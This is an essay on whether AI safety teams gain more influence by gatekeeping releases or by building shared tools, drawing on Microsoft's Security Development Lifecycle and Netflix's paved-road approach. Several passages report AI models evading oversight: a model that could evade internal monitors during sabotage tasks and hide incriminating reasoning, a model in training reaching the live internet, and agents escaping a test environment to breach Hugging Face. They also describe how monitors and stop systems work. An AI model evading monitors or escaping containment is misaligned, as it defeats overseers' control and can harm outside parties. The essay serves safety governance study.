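# Gatekeeping versus enabling as ways for an AI safety team to gain influence

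## The two strategies and the choice between them

Safety teams inside AI companies study how the company's models might cause harm and try to prevent it. They seldom decide on their own what the company releases, so they need influence over people with other goals, such as researchers, product managers and executives. One way to seek this influence is gatekeeping, in which the team has the power to review work and to delay it, set conditions on it or refuse it. The other is enabling, in which the team supplies tools, tests and help that make safe work easier or faster. A team can do some of both, but its staff and goodwill are limited, so doing more of one leaves less for the other.

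Suppose a company plans to release a model in two weeks. In a few test sessions, its safety team has seen the model delete files that the user had asked it to leave alone. The team does not know how often this happens or what causes it.

A team with a veto can refuse to approve the launch, though some vetoes can be appealed, usually to an executive. It can also set a condition, such as shipping the model without file access or to only a few hundred customers. But a veto alone doesn't let the team find out how common the fault is or repair it. For both, it depends on a product team that has just learned of the problem, has fourteen days left, and can fairly say that a handful of sessions are weak evidence.

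Suppose instead that the safety team has no veto but owns the tests and safeguards the product team uses. Its test for destructive actions has run on every saved version of the model for months, so the product team probably saw the first failures long before the final two weeks. The safety team can add the new cases to that test, measure the failure rate in a day or two, and adjust the monitor on the model's actions to require the user's approval before any deletion. The release may well go out on time. But if the failure rate stays high and the head of product wants to ship anyway, the safety team can argue against the release but can't block it.

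### How a model reaches the public

The last two weeks before release are late to act, and there are several earlier opportunities. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's path into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves from one stage to the next.

In the research stage, a model learns from a large body of text and then through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. A safety team can build the closed environment where this happens, watch the run, or have a say in whether it continues. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposed requiring structured safety documentation before every frontier reinforcement learning run proceeds. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, a full, evidence-based argument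 about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI called this something to build towards. Checking only at launch would miss risks that arise during development, and the UK's AI Security Institute says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge at this earlier stage.

Internal deployment begins when employees start using a model for practical work. A safety team can require an evaluation at this point, a test of what the model can do or how it behaves. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a "blocking alignment evaluation process" before internal use of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model the company released in September 2026. This is close to a launch-blocking criterion, which is a test result or other condition, set in advance, that a model must meet before release.

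Before releasing a model externally, a developer runs further evaluations and adds the safeguards that the results call for. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes this sequence for one model. OpenAI concluded from automated tests and expert assessments that Astra had reached its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company therefore trained Astra to refuse more reliably, added monitoring, and had testers try to defeat these protections, which delayed parts of development and release for several weeks. By OpenAI's own figures, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests in tests with prompts written to get around the restrictions, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

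Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards but has no veto. The company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the framework was under revision. By November, OpenAI was writing that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group, which leaves open how often the group must be consulted.

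A release usually comes in steps. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that a limited set of organisations received Astra first, that paying users and outside developers would follow within days, and that the strongest cyber capabilities stayed with a small group of trusted testers. A safety team can still act during the rollout by setting how quickly access widens or by monitoring the model in use.

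OpenAI documents this path in unusual detail, but other companies arrange it differently. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, compared developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found shared commitments on when to evaluate, when to halt development and how to provide oversight, although each policy takes its own approach. Most of the people who run the tests are employees. Kumari notes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do much of their testing internally.

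### Gates, paved roads and shared infrastructure

Much of the vocabulary for this choice comes from software security. In *Security for High Velocity Engineering*, Jason Chan took the contrast between gates and guardrails from traffic control. A review gate in development stops work until someone approves it, much as a toll booth stops a car for a check. A guardrail keeps the car on the road without stopping it.

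Chan, who led security at Netflix until 2021, preferred guardrails, especially what he calls the paved road, a set of "well-supported, optional solutions for common problems" that a central team maintains. His example is a programming interface for encryption. Engineers may write their own, but most have no reason to, because the security team's version is easier to use and comes with support. These solutions have safety built in, and teams choose them because they save work. Chan insists that they stay optional, since a solution everyone must use is a requirement.

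Shared safety infrastructure is a broader term. It covers the evaluations, classifiers (programs that sort text or actions into acceptable and suspect), monitoring and training tools that one team builds and many teams rely on, whether by choice or not. Research teams at OpenAI, for example, must use *Control Room*, a system that tracks and stops model workloads. In *Stopped in 35 secs*, Raj (2026) explains that each research job receives an identifier when it starts. Whenever the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Once a monitor calls for a stop, the job loses access to model output within 35 seconds. Any research job in which a model acts as an agent must also have an approved safety case. Control Room is therefore both a tool and a gate, because it gives researchers an emergency stop they would otherwise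 have to build and prevents them from running unapproved agents.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. A superior who knows too little about a proposal often approves whatever a better-informed subordinate suggests, which gives the subordinate real authority.

A gatekeeping team asks for formal authority. An enabling team may gain real authority without being granted it by any rule, because the people who run the tests know the most about the model. Conversely, a reviewer with a formal veto has little real authority if they know only what the product team chose to write down.

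### The case for gates

Those who favour gatekeeping argue that some launches should not happen, at least not yet. They hold that only someone free to refuse a launch can stop it, because helping with a launch does not settle whether it should happen.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants people outside the companies to hold part of that power. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that in late 2026 he called for mandatory testing by governments or third parties, with authorities able to block releases that pose unacceptable risks. He argued that voluntary action by individual companies would not be enough. Anthropic had meanwhile delayed the start of its next model's training from November to January to improve its security and alignment work, and said it might wait longer.

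A gate can be a fixed wait, which does not depend on anyone's judgement on the day. annawang (2026) proposes one in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A developer would file a fingerprint of each saved version of a model with an auditor and could then use that version only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed, perhaps 10 at first and up to 90 later. annawang argues that the wait should grow because more capable models have faults that short tests miss, such as those that appear over long tasks or when many agents work together. Anthropic has begun a voluntary 14-day wait before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. A fixed wait appeals to a safety team because the team does not have to win an argument about a few worrying test sessions two weeks before launch.

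Tools also fail, sometimes without anyone noticing. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety overview that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks, and that it was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. The evidence comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, and in other tests Astra followed restrictions better than the earlier model. Still, a team whose influence depends on a monitor is in an awkward position once it learns that the monitor can be evaded. A better monitor may take months to build, and until then the team's only useful advice may be to wait.

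### The case for enabling

The argument for enabling starts from how engineers respond to delay. If a security programme ignores their productivity, Chan warns, "Your developers will hate you and find ways to avoid engaging with you." Engineers then bypass the required review by skipping it, relabelling the work or moving it where no review applies. A team known as the "department of no" may therefore see less of the risky work than one that engineers welcome.

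A central team also has to grow more slowly than the company it serves, so any method that needs a meeting for every project falls behind. When Chan moved from VMware to Netflix in 2011, he went from a dozen software deployments a year to a dozen in a morning. At that speed, a reviewer either gives advice too late or delays every deployment.

Tools can cover work that no reviewer sees. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI now monitors all frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, along with employees' use of its coding agent, Codex. In September 2026 a model in training exploited a network misconfiguration and reached the live internet. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. OpenAI also tested the new monitoring on records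 of a July incident, in which its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In that replay, the monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the breach. The replay is weaker evidence than the September case because OpenAI already knew about the attack. The September case has a limit too, since the model had reached the internet before anyone noticed. But both incidents happened during training or testing, which a committee that meets before launches would not have been watching.

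It is less clear how far the argument from Netflix applies to an AI lab. In The Secure Developer podcast episode *Developer Empathy With Jason Chan*, Chan explained that engineers who left the paved road for security certificates had to find a supplier and handle renewals themselves, so staying on it saved them trouble. Safeguards on a model often burden the product team. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, and OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended. If the safe way to ship is slower or more expensive, product teams will not choose it for convenience, and someone will have to require it.

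A model release is also a much larger decision than a routine software update. Chan allowed for this in the same interview with a comparison to self-service checkout, where shoppers scan their own groceries but must talk to a person to buy alcohol or cigarettes. This approach, known as risk tiering, sorts launches by expected risk so that low-risk ones pass quickly and the rest get close review. The enabling strategy therefore still includes some gates, and much of the disagreement is about how many launches need one.

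### Usefulness and independence

A safety team is independent if it can reach and report an unwelcome judgement without depending on the people it affects. An enabling team depends on those people a good deal. It needs product teams to adopt its tools, may need their support at budget time, and may lose their cooperation on the next model if it refuses them something this month. It also drifts into self-review, judging the safety of something it helped to build. If its monitor made a release acceptable, for example, the team has a stake in concluding that the monitor works.

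Chan's position at Netflix illustrates the difficulty. He reported to the chief product officer, who also ran engineering, and his peers were the vice-presidents of engineering. This put security close to the work, but if he had wanted to stop a product, his own superior would have been the person responsible for that product.

Standing apart from the work also has a drawback, because the team has to ask for its information. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed them but argued that they fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had pledged. Under the terms for one assessor, Apollo Research, OpenAI may ask for the removal of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to employees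 unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to attest. These terms give some protection to the right to report bad news, which is different from a right to stop a release.

Does a team that lives by being useful lose the ability to say no? One can argue it either way, since usefulness brings the information that makes a refusal credible and also the ties that make it costly. Software security, law, banking, laboratory safety, aerospace and social media all have specialists who have faced the same choice, some of them for decades. Five questions make their experience comparable with that of the AI labs:

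1. Who could refuse the work, and at what point?
2. What did the specialists build, and did anyone have to use it?
3. Who could overrule them?
4. What happened to the launches, projects or trades in question, including those that went round the review?
5. What did the arrangement cost in independence? A team can keep its veto on paper and stop using it, so the thing to look for is whether it still reported findings that its colleagues did not want to hear.

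## Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle after 2002

One central team at Microsoft helped engineers write safer software and later also reviewed that software before release. Steve Lipner, then the company's director of security assurance, told Stevenson in *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner* that Microsoft created the team, called the Secure Windows Initiative, in early 2000. The team was meant to remove vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker can exploit, from all of the company's products. Lipner recalled in *The Security Development Lifecycle* (2010) that it began with three program managers who reviewed Windows.

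In *Inside the Secure Windows Initiative* (Howard, 2000), which is dated January 2000 but also covers 2001, team member Michael Howard described something close to a consulting service and mentioned no power to hold back a release. On a "Security Review Day", the team taught a product group about common flaws, the group's engineers searched their own code, and everyone met again to sort through what they had found. The team trained more than 3,000 people in a year and answered over 50 emails a day, many of them about whether a piece of code or a fix was safe.

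In a 2022 collection on Microsoft's security blog, Howard recalled that this help worked well but "simply wasn't scalable". Developers kept asking the same questions, so he and his colleague David LeBlanc put the answers in a book, *Writing Secure Code*.

In 2001 two worms, programs that spread by themselves between computers, struck Microsoft products. They were called Code Red and Nimda, and some customers began to reconsider using Microsoft's web server. Code Red infected more than 300,000 computers, according to eWeek. It used a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold, and an attacker uses the excess to take control. Microsoft told SecurityWeek, for *Microsoft Shares Untold Story Behind Security Development Lifecycle*, that in the early 2000s it had to bus engineers to its customer support centre to answer calls about security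 incidents.

### A memo and a two-month stoppage

The idea of stopping work to fix security flaws came from a smaller project. In late 2001 the team behind .NET, Microsoft's new platform for building software, found worrying flaws shortly before release. It paused development, trained everyone and looked for more flaws. Lipner's colleagues then asked whether Windows could do the same. Glenn Pittaway, later Microsoft's senior director of software security, told SecurityWeek that people at first thought the idea was ridiculous, because Windows was a "9,000-person supertanker".

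Lipner's team nevertheless drew up a plan in December 2001 and got approval from senior managers. On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, sent all employees a memo titled "Trustworthy computing". He wrote that when the company had to choose between adding features and resolving security issues, "we need to choose security". The Register, which printed the memo in *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002), wondered whether it was a public relations exercise. The initiative was Microsoft's third on security in a year, but Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, thought it had a better chance of success than the earlier ones, partly because it came from the company's top executive.

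In the last week of January, about four members of the security team trained 8,500 people in ten sessions. The whole Windows division stopped normal development on 1 February. Engineers worked out how someone might attack each part of Windows, reviewed code and tested attacks. The team had built a database to ensure that an individual developer signed off on every file. Microsoft reported that engineers found half of the bugs by analysing possible threats.

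Cherry's *Security Coding Halt, New Hires* (2002) described a planned one-month suspension. It lasted about two months, and Microsoft delayed its next server system, which became Windows Server 2003. Lipner put the effort at 1,400 to 1,500 work years, which fits 8,500 people working for two months. MCPmag's *Microsoft Exec Trustworthy Computing More than a Slogan* (2002) reported that a finance executive estimated the cost at about $100 million, which Lipner thought was probably low. Datamation's *Microsoft Promises a More Secure 2003* later gave figures of ten weeks, 11,000 engineers and a cost of $200 million.

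The four trainers could not have halted Windows development by themselves. Lipner said the work in every development group "simply wouldn't have happened" without the Trustworthy Computing initiative. But the executives also needed the team, which had spent two years learning where Microsoft's code tended to fail and already had a book and a training course. The executives' order to stop and think about security would have achieved much less if nobody had known what to teach the engineers.

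### The lifecycle from planning to release

A stoppage of this size is difficult to repeat, and it comes late, when a design is harder to change. Microsoft therefore spread the same activities across the whole development process and called the result the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL). Lipner found executives surprisingly easy to persuade because they had seen the attacks, and because the stoppages had already produced improvements. eWeek dates the formal process to January 2004, but in Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*, Lipner says it launched that July. He called the first version "pretty rough".

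*The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) sets out the process in phases. A team building a program to open pictures received by email can serve as an example.

In the requirements phase, the product team asks the central team for a security adviser, known inside Microsoft as the "security buddy". The adviser reviews the plans, answers questions and sets the security milestones the product must meet, based on its size, complexity and risk. The adviser stays until release and tells the product's managers whether the security work is on track, to avoid surprises at the end.

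**Design.** The product team lists the ways an attacker could reach the program and turns off features that most users don't need. It then carries out threat modelling, in which engineers identify what they need to protect in each component, how someone could get at it, how likely an attack is and what would prevent it. With the picture viewer, they would soon notice that a stranger can send a file designed to crash the program or take it over. The central team considered threat modelling the most valuable part of the SDL. Bug counts understate its value because it prevents some flaws from being written.

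The product team can also set extra conditions for release at this stage. For example, a product that attackers often target might be blocked from launching until it has gone a certain period without anyone outside the company reporting a flaw that is still in the new version.

**Implementation.** Engineers use automated tools as they write the code. Static analysis tools examine code without running it and flag patterns that often cause vulnerabilities, such as buffer overflows. Fuzzing tools run a program on malformed input to expose failures. For the picture viewer, a tester might change random bytes in thousands of valid images and see which ones crash it. Neither method finds everything, so trained developers also review the code by hand.

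Much of this was compulsory. Howard's *How Do They Do It?* listed functions that engineers could no longer use in new code, including a common one for copying text, and gave safer replacements for most of them. Engineers also had to turn on a setting in the compiler, the tool that translates code into a working program, to detect some buffer overflows while a program runs. This took almost no effort, and Lipner described the slowdown as inconsequential. Microsoft made its safer tools easy to use and then required them, whereas Chan's paved road at Netflix was optional. Google later built safe defaults further into its coding tools.

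In the verification phase, when the software is complete enough for outside users to try, the product team holds a "security push", a shorter version of the 2002 stoppage. Lipner and Howard acknowledged that the timing was originally accidental, because Windows happened to be at this stage when the first push started. Microsoft kept this timing because it let engineers check the finished product, including old code left unchanged in the new version.

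**Release and support.** The central team conducts a Final Security Review before release. When somebody reports a vulnerability after release, staff work out how it got into the product and which test or tool could have caught it. They use the answers to change the training, the tools or the SDL itself. Microsoft at first updated the SDL every six months.

The SDL combined enabling and gatekeeping. The Secure Windows Initiative team trained engineers, provided advisers and ran the final review. The team was small by design, and Lipner and Howard wanted advisers to help product teams solve their own problems.

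### How the Final Security Review worked

The review was meant to determine whether the software was secure enough to release to customers. It took place two to six months before completion, depending on the software's scope. By then the code had to be stable, with few changes still to come, but there was usually time to rework parts of it.

The product team first filled in a questionnaire and met a reviewer. Howard's sample questions include which communication protocols the team had fuzzed and whether, and why, any code ran with the highest system privileges. The reviewers used the answers to decide where to look. They then went through bugs that the product team had decided not to fix, in case some were mislabeled security flaws. They also checked the product for flaws recently found in similar products, including competitors'. For major releases, testers tried to break in, sometimes with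 help from an outside company.

Lipner and Howard wrote that the review was supposed to give the product team and top management a picture of how well the software would stand up to attack, and was "not simply a pass/fail exercise". They did not expect the reviewers to find every remaining vulnerability, which would have been impossible.

For the same reason, a review that found many flaws meant that the earlier work had gone wrong. If testers spend two weeks attacking the picture viewer and find 20 serious flaws, they have still tried only a small share of the possible attacks. The program probably contains many more flaws of the same kinds, which would remain after those 20 were fixed. Lipner and Howard said that the product team should return to the phase that failed and fix the cause, for instance by improving its training or tools. An AI safety team that finds several faults in a handful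 of test sessions just before a model launch has similar reason to think that more faults remain and that the earlier work needs correcting.

It is less clear who could refuse a release. Howard wrote that the reviewers' findings led, at the end of the review, to a decision to release the software or rework parts of it, but he did not say who made that decision. Lipner and Howard reported that the review significantly affected which features were switched on by default in Windows Server 2003. *Microsoft Security Efforts Just the Beginning* (Fisher, 2002) reported that by November 2002 Microsoft was putting every product through a security review before release.

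The team's authority came from the top of the company. In Naraine's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* (2005), Howard said that the SDL was "absolutely mandatory" and that the directive came from Gates and Steve Ballmer, the chief executive. Microsoft tracked compliance with its training rules up to the level of vice-president. A product manager who ignored the process would therefore have been defying Gates and Ballmer as well as a security adviser.

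The rules also made it harder to avoid the review. In 2005 the SDL applied to software that people would use in organisations, connect to a network or use to handle personal information. Howard estimated that this covered about 90% of Microsoft's products. Simple stand-alone programs, such as games for very young children, were exempt. By 2012, Microsoft's published guidance included products aimed at children aged 13 and under. Under the same guidance, a product had to meet the requirements in force when its team registered it for review, which gave the team a stable target. At release, it also had to meet every requirement that was more than a year old, so a team could not keep old rules for years by registering early.

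Lipner and Howard called the final review independent because the reviewers did not belong to the product team. That separation was a real protection, but the central team could still be reviewing the results of its own advice, because it had trained and advised the engineers whose work it judged. The team also worked in Microsoft's security business unit, which Cherry's February 2002 report placed in the Windows Division, and Windows was the most important product it reviewed. This does not show that reviewers softened their findings. However, the published accounts come mainly from people who ran the programme, and they describe no dispute in which a product executive overruled the team or the team stopped a launch against an executive's wishes.

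### What the bulletin counts show

Microsoft measured its progress by counting security bulletins, the notices it issues when it fixes vulnerabilities in released products. Lipner and Howard compared the first year of Windows 2000, which Microsoft developed without the SDL, with the first year of Windows Server 2003, which went through most of it. For the SQL Server database and the Exchange email server, they compared equal periods before and after a service pack (a large collection of fixes) that followed a security push.

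Microsoft published counts for slightly different periods in 2004:

| Product | Earlier count | Later count | Length of each period |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003, critical and important bulletins only | 40 | 9 | First 320 days on sale |
| SQL Server 2000, before and after Service Pack 3 | 13 | 3 | 15 months |
| Exchange 2000, before and after Service Pack 3 | 7 | 1 | 21 months |

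In March 2005, Naraine gave higher totals of 62 bulletins for Windows 2000 and 24 for Windows Server 2003, but did not state the period they covered. The total for Windows Server 2003 is about 61% lower than for Windows 2000 on those figures, and 78% lower on Microsoft's. Lipner and Howard also reported that IIS 6, the web server in Windows Server 2003, needed one bulletin in two years, for a component that Windows did not install by default. IIS 6 was a successor to the software that Code Red had attacked.

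These differences are large and in the same direction for several products, but Lipner and Howard cautioned that it was "premature" to make conclusive claims because the samples were small and the periods short.

All the data came from Microsoft, which also had to judge severity. The company did not yet use the "important" rating when Windows 2000 came out, so staff later rated the old bulletins under the newer system. Microsoft insisted in *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004) that it had applied the same rules to both products, with "no trickery". Nobody outside Microsoft appears to have repeated the ratings.

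The number of bulletins is also an imperfect measure, since one bulletin can cover several vulnerabilities. In October 2003, partway through the period for Windows Server 2003, Microsoft began releasing fixes monthly. That may have encouraged staff to combine fixes, which would reduce the number of bulletins but not the number of flaws.

There was also no control group of similar products that went without the new process over the same period. SQL Server and Exchange had been on sale for some time before their service packs, so researchers may already have found the easiest flaws. For Windows, the falling count would instead understate the improvement if more people were looking for vulnerabilities in 2003 than in 2000. Microsoft's total number of bulletins also fell, from 72 in 2002 to 51 in 2003 and 45 in 2004, but those totals include both products that had followed the new process and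 products that had not.

Later claims were stronger, but there was still little published evidence for them. Howard's answer to whether the SDL worked was "a resounding Yes!" He said security defects had fallen by 50 to 60% but didn't explain how he had measured this. Microsoft later reported that Windows Vista was on course to have about half as many vulnerabilities as the previous version of Windows. Outside analysts argued over such figures, and Dark Reading's *Microsoft's Security Development Life Cycle (SDL) Metrics* asked the company to publish more about how well the process was working.

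The early results probably reflect a real improvement, but we cannot tell from them how much of it came from the power to stop work and how much from the help engineers received. Training, tools, executive orders and the final review all arrived within about a year, and nobody withheld any of them to measure its effect. The results also come from products that had received only parts of the SDL, mainly a long stoppage and, for Windows Server 2003, the final review. The first products to go through the complete SDL came out in November 2005, according to Microsoft (2005).

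### What remained after the sponsors left

As the SDL spread beyond Windows, product teams complained that it suited Windows better than their own work. Cloud services were a bigger problem, because engineers change them continually and there may be no final release to review. For these projects, Microsoft sorted requirements by how often a team had to meet them. Teams had to meet the most critical requirements in every sprint, a development cycle that usually lasts a few weeks. They had to meet others only once, and the rest in rotation.

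The central team also relied more on software. Lipner recalled that it began with tools for finding flaws, then added others to help product teams record their compliance and advisers do their jobs. From late 2007 it updated the SDL once a year instead of twice, partly to leave more time for building and testing those tools. One of them guided ordinary software designers through threat modelling, which had previously required an expert. Engineers can keep using tools like this when executives change.

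Of the sponsors, Gates gave up full-time work at Microsoft in 2008, and Ballmer stepped down as chief executive in February 2014. That September, during a round of layoffs, Microsoft dissolved Trustworthy Computing as a separate group. It moved some of the staff to its cloud and enterprise division and others to its legal department. Losing the separate group could have weakened security, but the reorganisation also put security engineers closer to the people building cloud services, as a supporter of enabling might have recommended.

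The SDL itself survived, and Microsoft still describes its processes as mandatory. Mark Cartwright, a security manager, wrote in Microsoft's 2022 collection that the company had extended it to open-source software and AI. Yet in 2023 a hacking group linked to China broke into the email accounts of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including senior US officials. The group had obtained a Microsoft signing key, a secret the company's systems use to check that a user has permission to log in.

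The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, investigated the attack and concluded in an April 2024 report that Microsoft could have prevented it and that the company's security culture was inadequate. The stolen key dated from 2016. Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys by hand in 2021, after the procedure caused a large outage, and had not automated the process. The State Department, a customer, noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did.

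A Final Security Review of a new product might well have missed this failure, which lay in how Microsoft ran a service over several years. The original SDL dealt mainly with how engineers wrote software that customers would install. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, had pointed out in the 2022 collection that the company now had to operate software securely as well as develop it. A review covers only what is submitted to it, and no product launch required anyone to recheck an old key.

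The Board also concluded that Microsoft had drifted away from the priorities in Gates's memo, and recommended that the company consider delaying new cloud features until it had made substantial security improvements. It is hard to say how much the 2014 break-up contributed, because the attack came nine years later, after cloud computing had grown a great deal. But the tools, training and mandatory process all outlived the group, and they were not enough to keep security ahead of other goals.

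Microsoft had announced a new programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023 and expanded it in May 2024. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, told employees to "do security" when it conflicted with another priority, an instruction very close to the one Gates had given in 2002. This time the company also tied part of its senior leaders' pay to progress on security. In its progress report of April 2025, Microsoft said the effort had taken the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months. It counted five of the programme's 28 objectives as nearly complete and reported significant progress on another 11. Like the bulletin counts, these figures are Microsoft's own measurements.

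## Netflix and Google: replacing security gates with safer defaults

In the years after Gates's memo, Jason Chan spent two and a half years as a consultant to Microsoft, assessing products and training developers. He took the SDL approach with him when he went to lead security at VMware in 2009. It fitted well enough there, because a security review of a few days made little difference to an already slow release process. Chan recalls that VMware updated its online services once a month, with 50 to 60 people in a room, 12 to 18 hours of downtime and a Word document of more than 100 pages that listed the steps.

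Netflix, which had about 600 employees when he joined, worked much faster. By 2013, when he introduced the slogan "guardrails, not gates" at a security conference, it was releasing new code to its customer-facing systems about 200 times a day. TechWell's *How Netflix Handles DevOps, Automation, and Security* (2015) put the daily number in the thousands. Reviewing 200 releases for half an hour each would take 100 hours a day, the full-time work of about 13 security engineers. They would also have to work odd hours. William Bengtson, a Netflix security engineer, said in PortSwigger's *Netflix security engineer discusses what goes on behind the scenes* that anyone could release a change at 5pm on a Friday, after everyone else had left, if they took responsibility for the result.

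### How a security team becomes the "department of no"

Engineers in many companies call their security team the "department of no". A reviewer who must approve a project before launch usually sees it only once, late in development, and as an outsider. If the reviewer approves it and an attacker breaks in, people will ask why it was approved, but if the reviewer refuses and the launch slips by a month, the delay mostly hurts the product team. The reviewer therefore has good reason to refuse, or at least to ask for one more test. Engineers learn that talking to security takes time and rarely gets them anything they wanted.

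A team can get into this position without a veto. *A Pragmatic Approach for Internal Security Partnerships*, the tl;dr sec newsletter's summary of a talk by Scott Behrens and Esha Kanekar of Netflix, describes the early days of the company's application security team. The team would pick an application at random, find a batch of flaws, write a report with standard recommendations and send it to the engineering manager. Engineers often left the flaws unfixed, and relations became adversarial. Several security teams were also sending requests marked "high priority", with no indication of which should come first. None of these teams was blocking releases, but finding flaws and leaving others to fix them was apparently enough to cause conflict.

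### The arithmetic of a review queue

The delay at a gate depends mainly on how close the reviewers are to being fully busy. Consider an invented example. A security team can complete 10 reviews a week. Requests arrive at random, some reviews take longer than others, and the team handles them one at a time in order. In the standard model of such a queue, the average time from request to decision is

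average time in weeks = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

where both quantities are reviews per week. If 9 requests arrive each week, the average time is 1/(10 − 9), or one week. If 9.8 arrive, it is 1/(10 − 9.8), or five weeks. The workload has grown by about 9% and the delay has grown fivefold. This happens because the team cannot save up its idle hours. When few requests come in, some of its time goes unused, and when many come in together a backlog forms that it has almost no spare capacity to clear.

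Now suppose the team builds a self-service route that handles half of the 9.8 weekly requests. Each of the remaining 4.9 takes 1/(10 − 4.9), or about 0.2 weeks, which is one working day. Engineers who still need a review get it 25 times sooner, and the rest don't have to wait at all.

Hiring would also help. If reviewers could handle 11 requests a week instead of 10, the 9.8 arriving each week would take about 0.8 weeks each on average, so a manager with a full queue might reasonably start there. But hiring can't keep up with a fast-growing company for long, and neither can self-service unless it handles a growing share of requests. If requests doubled to 19.6 a week and self-service still handled only half, reviewers would again get 9.8 a week and the average delay would return to five weeks.

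The calculation also assumes that the requests leaving the queue take as much work as those that stay. A self-service route usually takes the easy ones. If those needed only a few minutes each, removing them would leave the reviewers nearly as busy as before, and the queue would hardly get shorter. So a team that wants shorter queues has to find something that takes up a lot of reviewers' time and that software can handle. At Netflix, one candidate was the login.

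### Netflix's gateway for internal applications

As Netflix moved into producing its own films and series, it needed many applications for the people who make them. The security team wanted to make these applications safer and simplify its process for approving them. Thomas (2022), in *Productizing Security For Leverage and Scale*, recalled that developers faced too many requirements and that checklists made this worse. But authentication greatly reduced the risk by itself, because a stranger has much less chance to exploit an application's other flaws if it reliably establishes who each user is before it does anything else.

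The security team therefore worked with the team that ran Netflix's cloud gateway to put strong authentication into a shared service called Wall-E. The gateway receives each user's request from the internet and checks the user's identity before passing the request to the application. Developers do not have to write a login system for their application, and security staff do not have to inspect a different one for every application.

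Adopting the gateway mostly saved teams time. *The Show Must Go On* (Hasnain, 2021) quotes Netflix's account that a team could go from an empty code repository to a secure application on the internet in a little under 10 minutes. Netflix estimated that automatic set-up and a shorter security review together saved developers days, if not weeks, on each application. It also noted that developers "didn't necessarily care" that the gateway had begun as a security project.

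The 10-minute figure was for a typical application with no unusual security complications. Thomas says that such an application "(usually)" needed no manual review, so reviewers still handled some exceptions. He also gives much of the credit to Netflix's developer productivity group, which suggests that the security team could not have built this alone. It is harder to say how much safer the applications became, because Thomas labels the numbers in his chart of the fall in risk as fake.

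The gateway was one part of a wider paved road. tl;dr sec lists other controls that came with Netflix's most common languages and frameworks, including authorisation, which determines what an identified user may do, and encrypted connections in which two services prove their identities to each other. Netflix's standard authentication library also kept good logs, so developers could see who was using their application and find faults more easily. Developers who wanted a person to review their code could still request it by mentioning the security team in the proposed change.

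According to tl;dr sec's *Securing Netflix at Scale, AWS PrivEsc Playground, Career Advice*, the security team had no power to mandate the gateway. Developers could decline to use it, but Netflix funded only one such product. Netflix credited much of its success to that commitment, because several "right-ish" ways of doing the same job would have been much less useful.

In SC Media's *How Product-Led Security Leads to Paved Roads*, Julia Knecht, who has worked on such platforms, argues that a paved road has an effect only when people adopt it. Netflix used a tool called Penguin Shortbread to find every running application reachable from the internet, group them by organisation, and record which security controls each one used. It combined this record with facts such as the age of the operating system to estimate risk. A security engineer could then start a meeting by congratulating a team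 on using the standard login for all its high-risk applications, and suggest which control to add next. Behrens and Kanekar admitted that the risk scores were "a bit arbitrary", and were planning a fuller inventory to check whether applications used the controls properly.

Teams that declined faced few consequences, and security staff came back to them later. Chan's rule was that people who left the paved road became responsible for the consequences, but Thomas lists this among the unsolved problems. If a team builds its own login and an attacker gets through it, the security team may still have to deal with the failure. Netflix also had limited visibility into applications off the road, which were the ones it most needed to see. Thomas adds that some teams have to be different from the rest, and a company that serves everyone else well can quickly alienate them.

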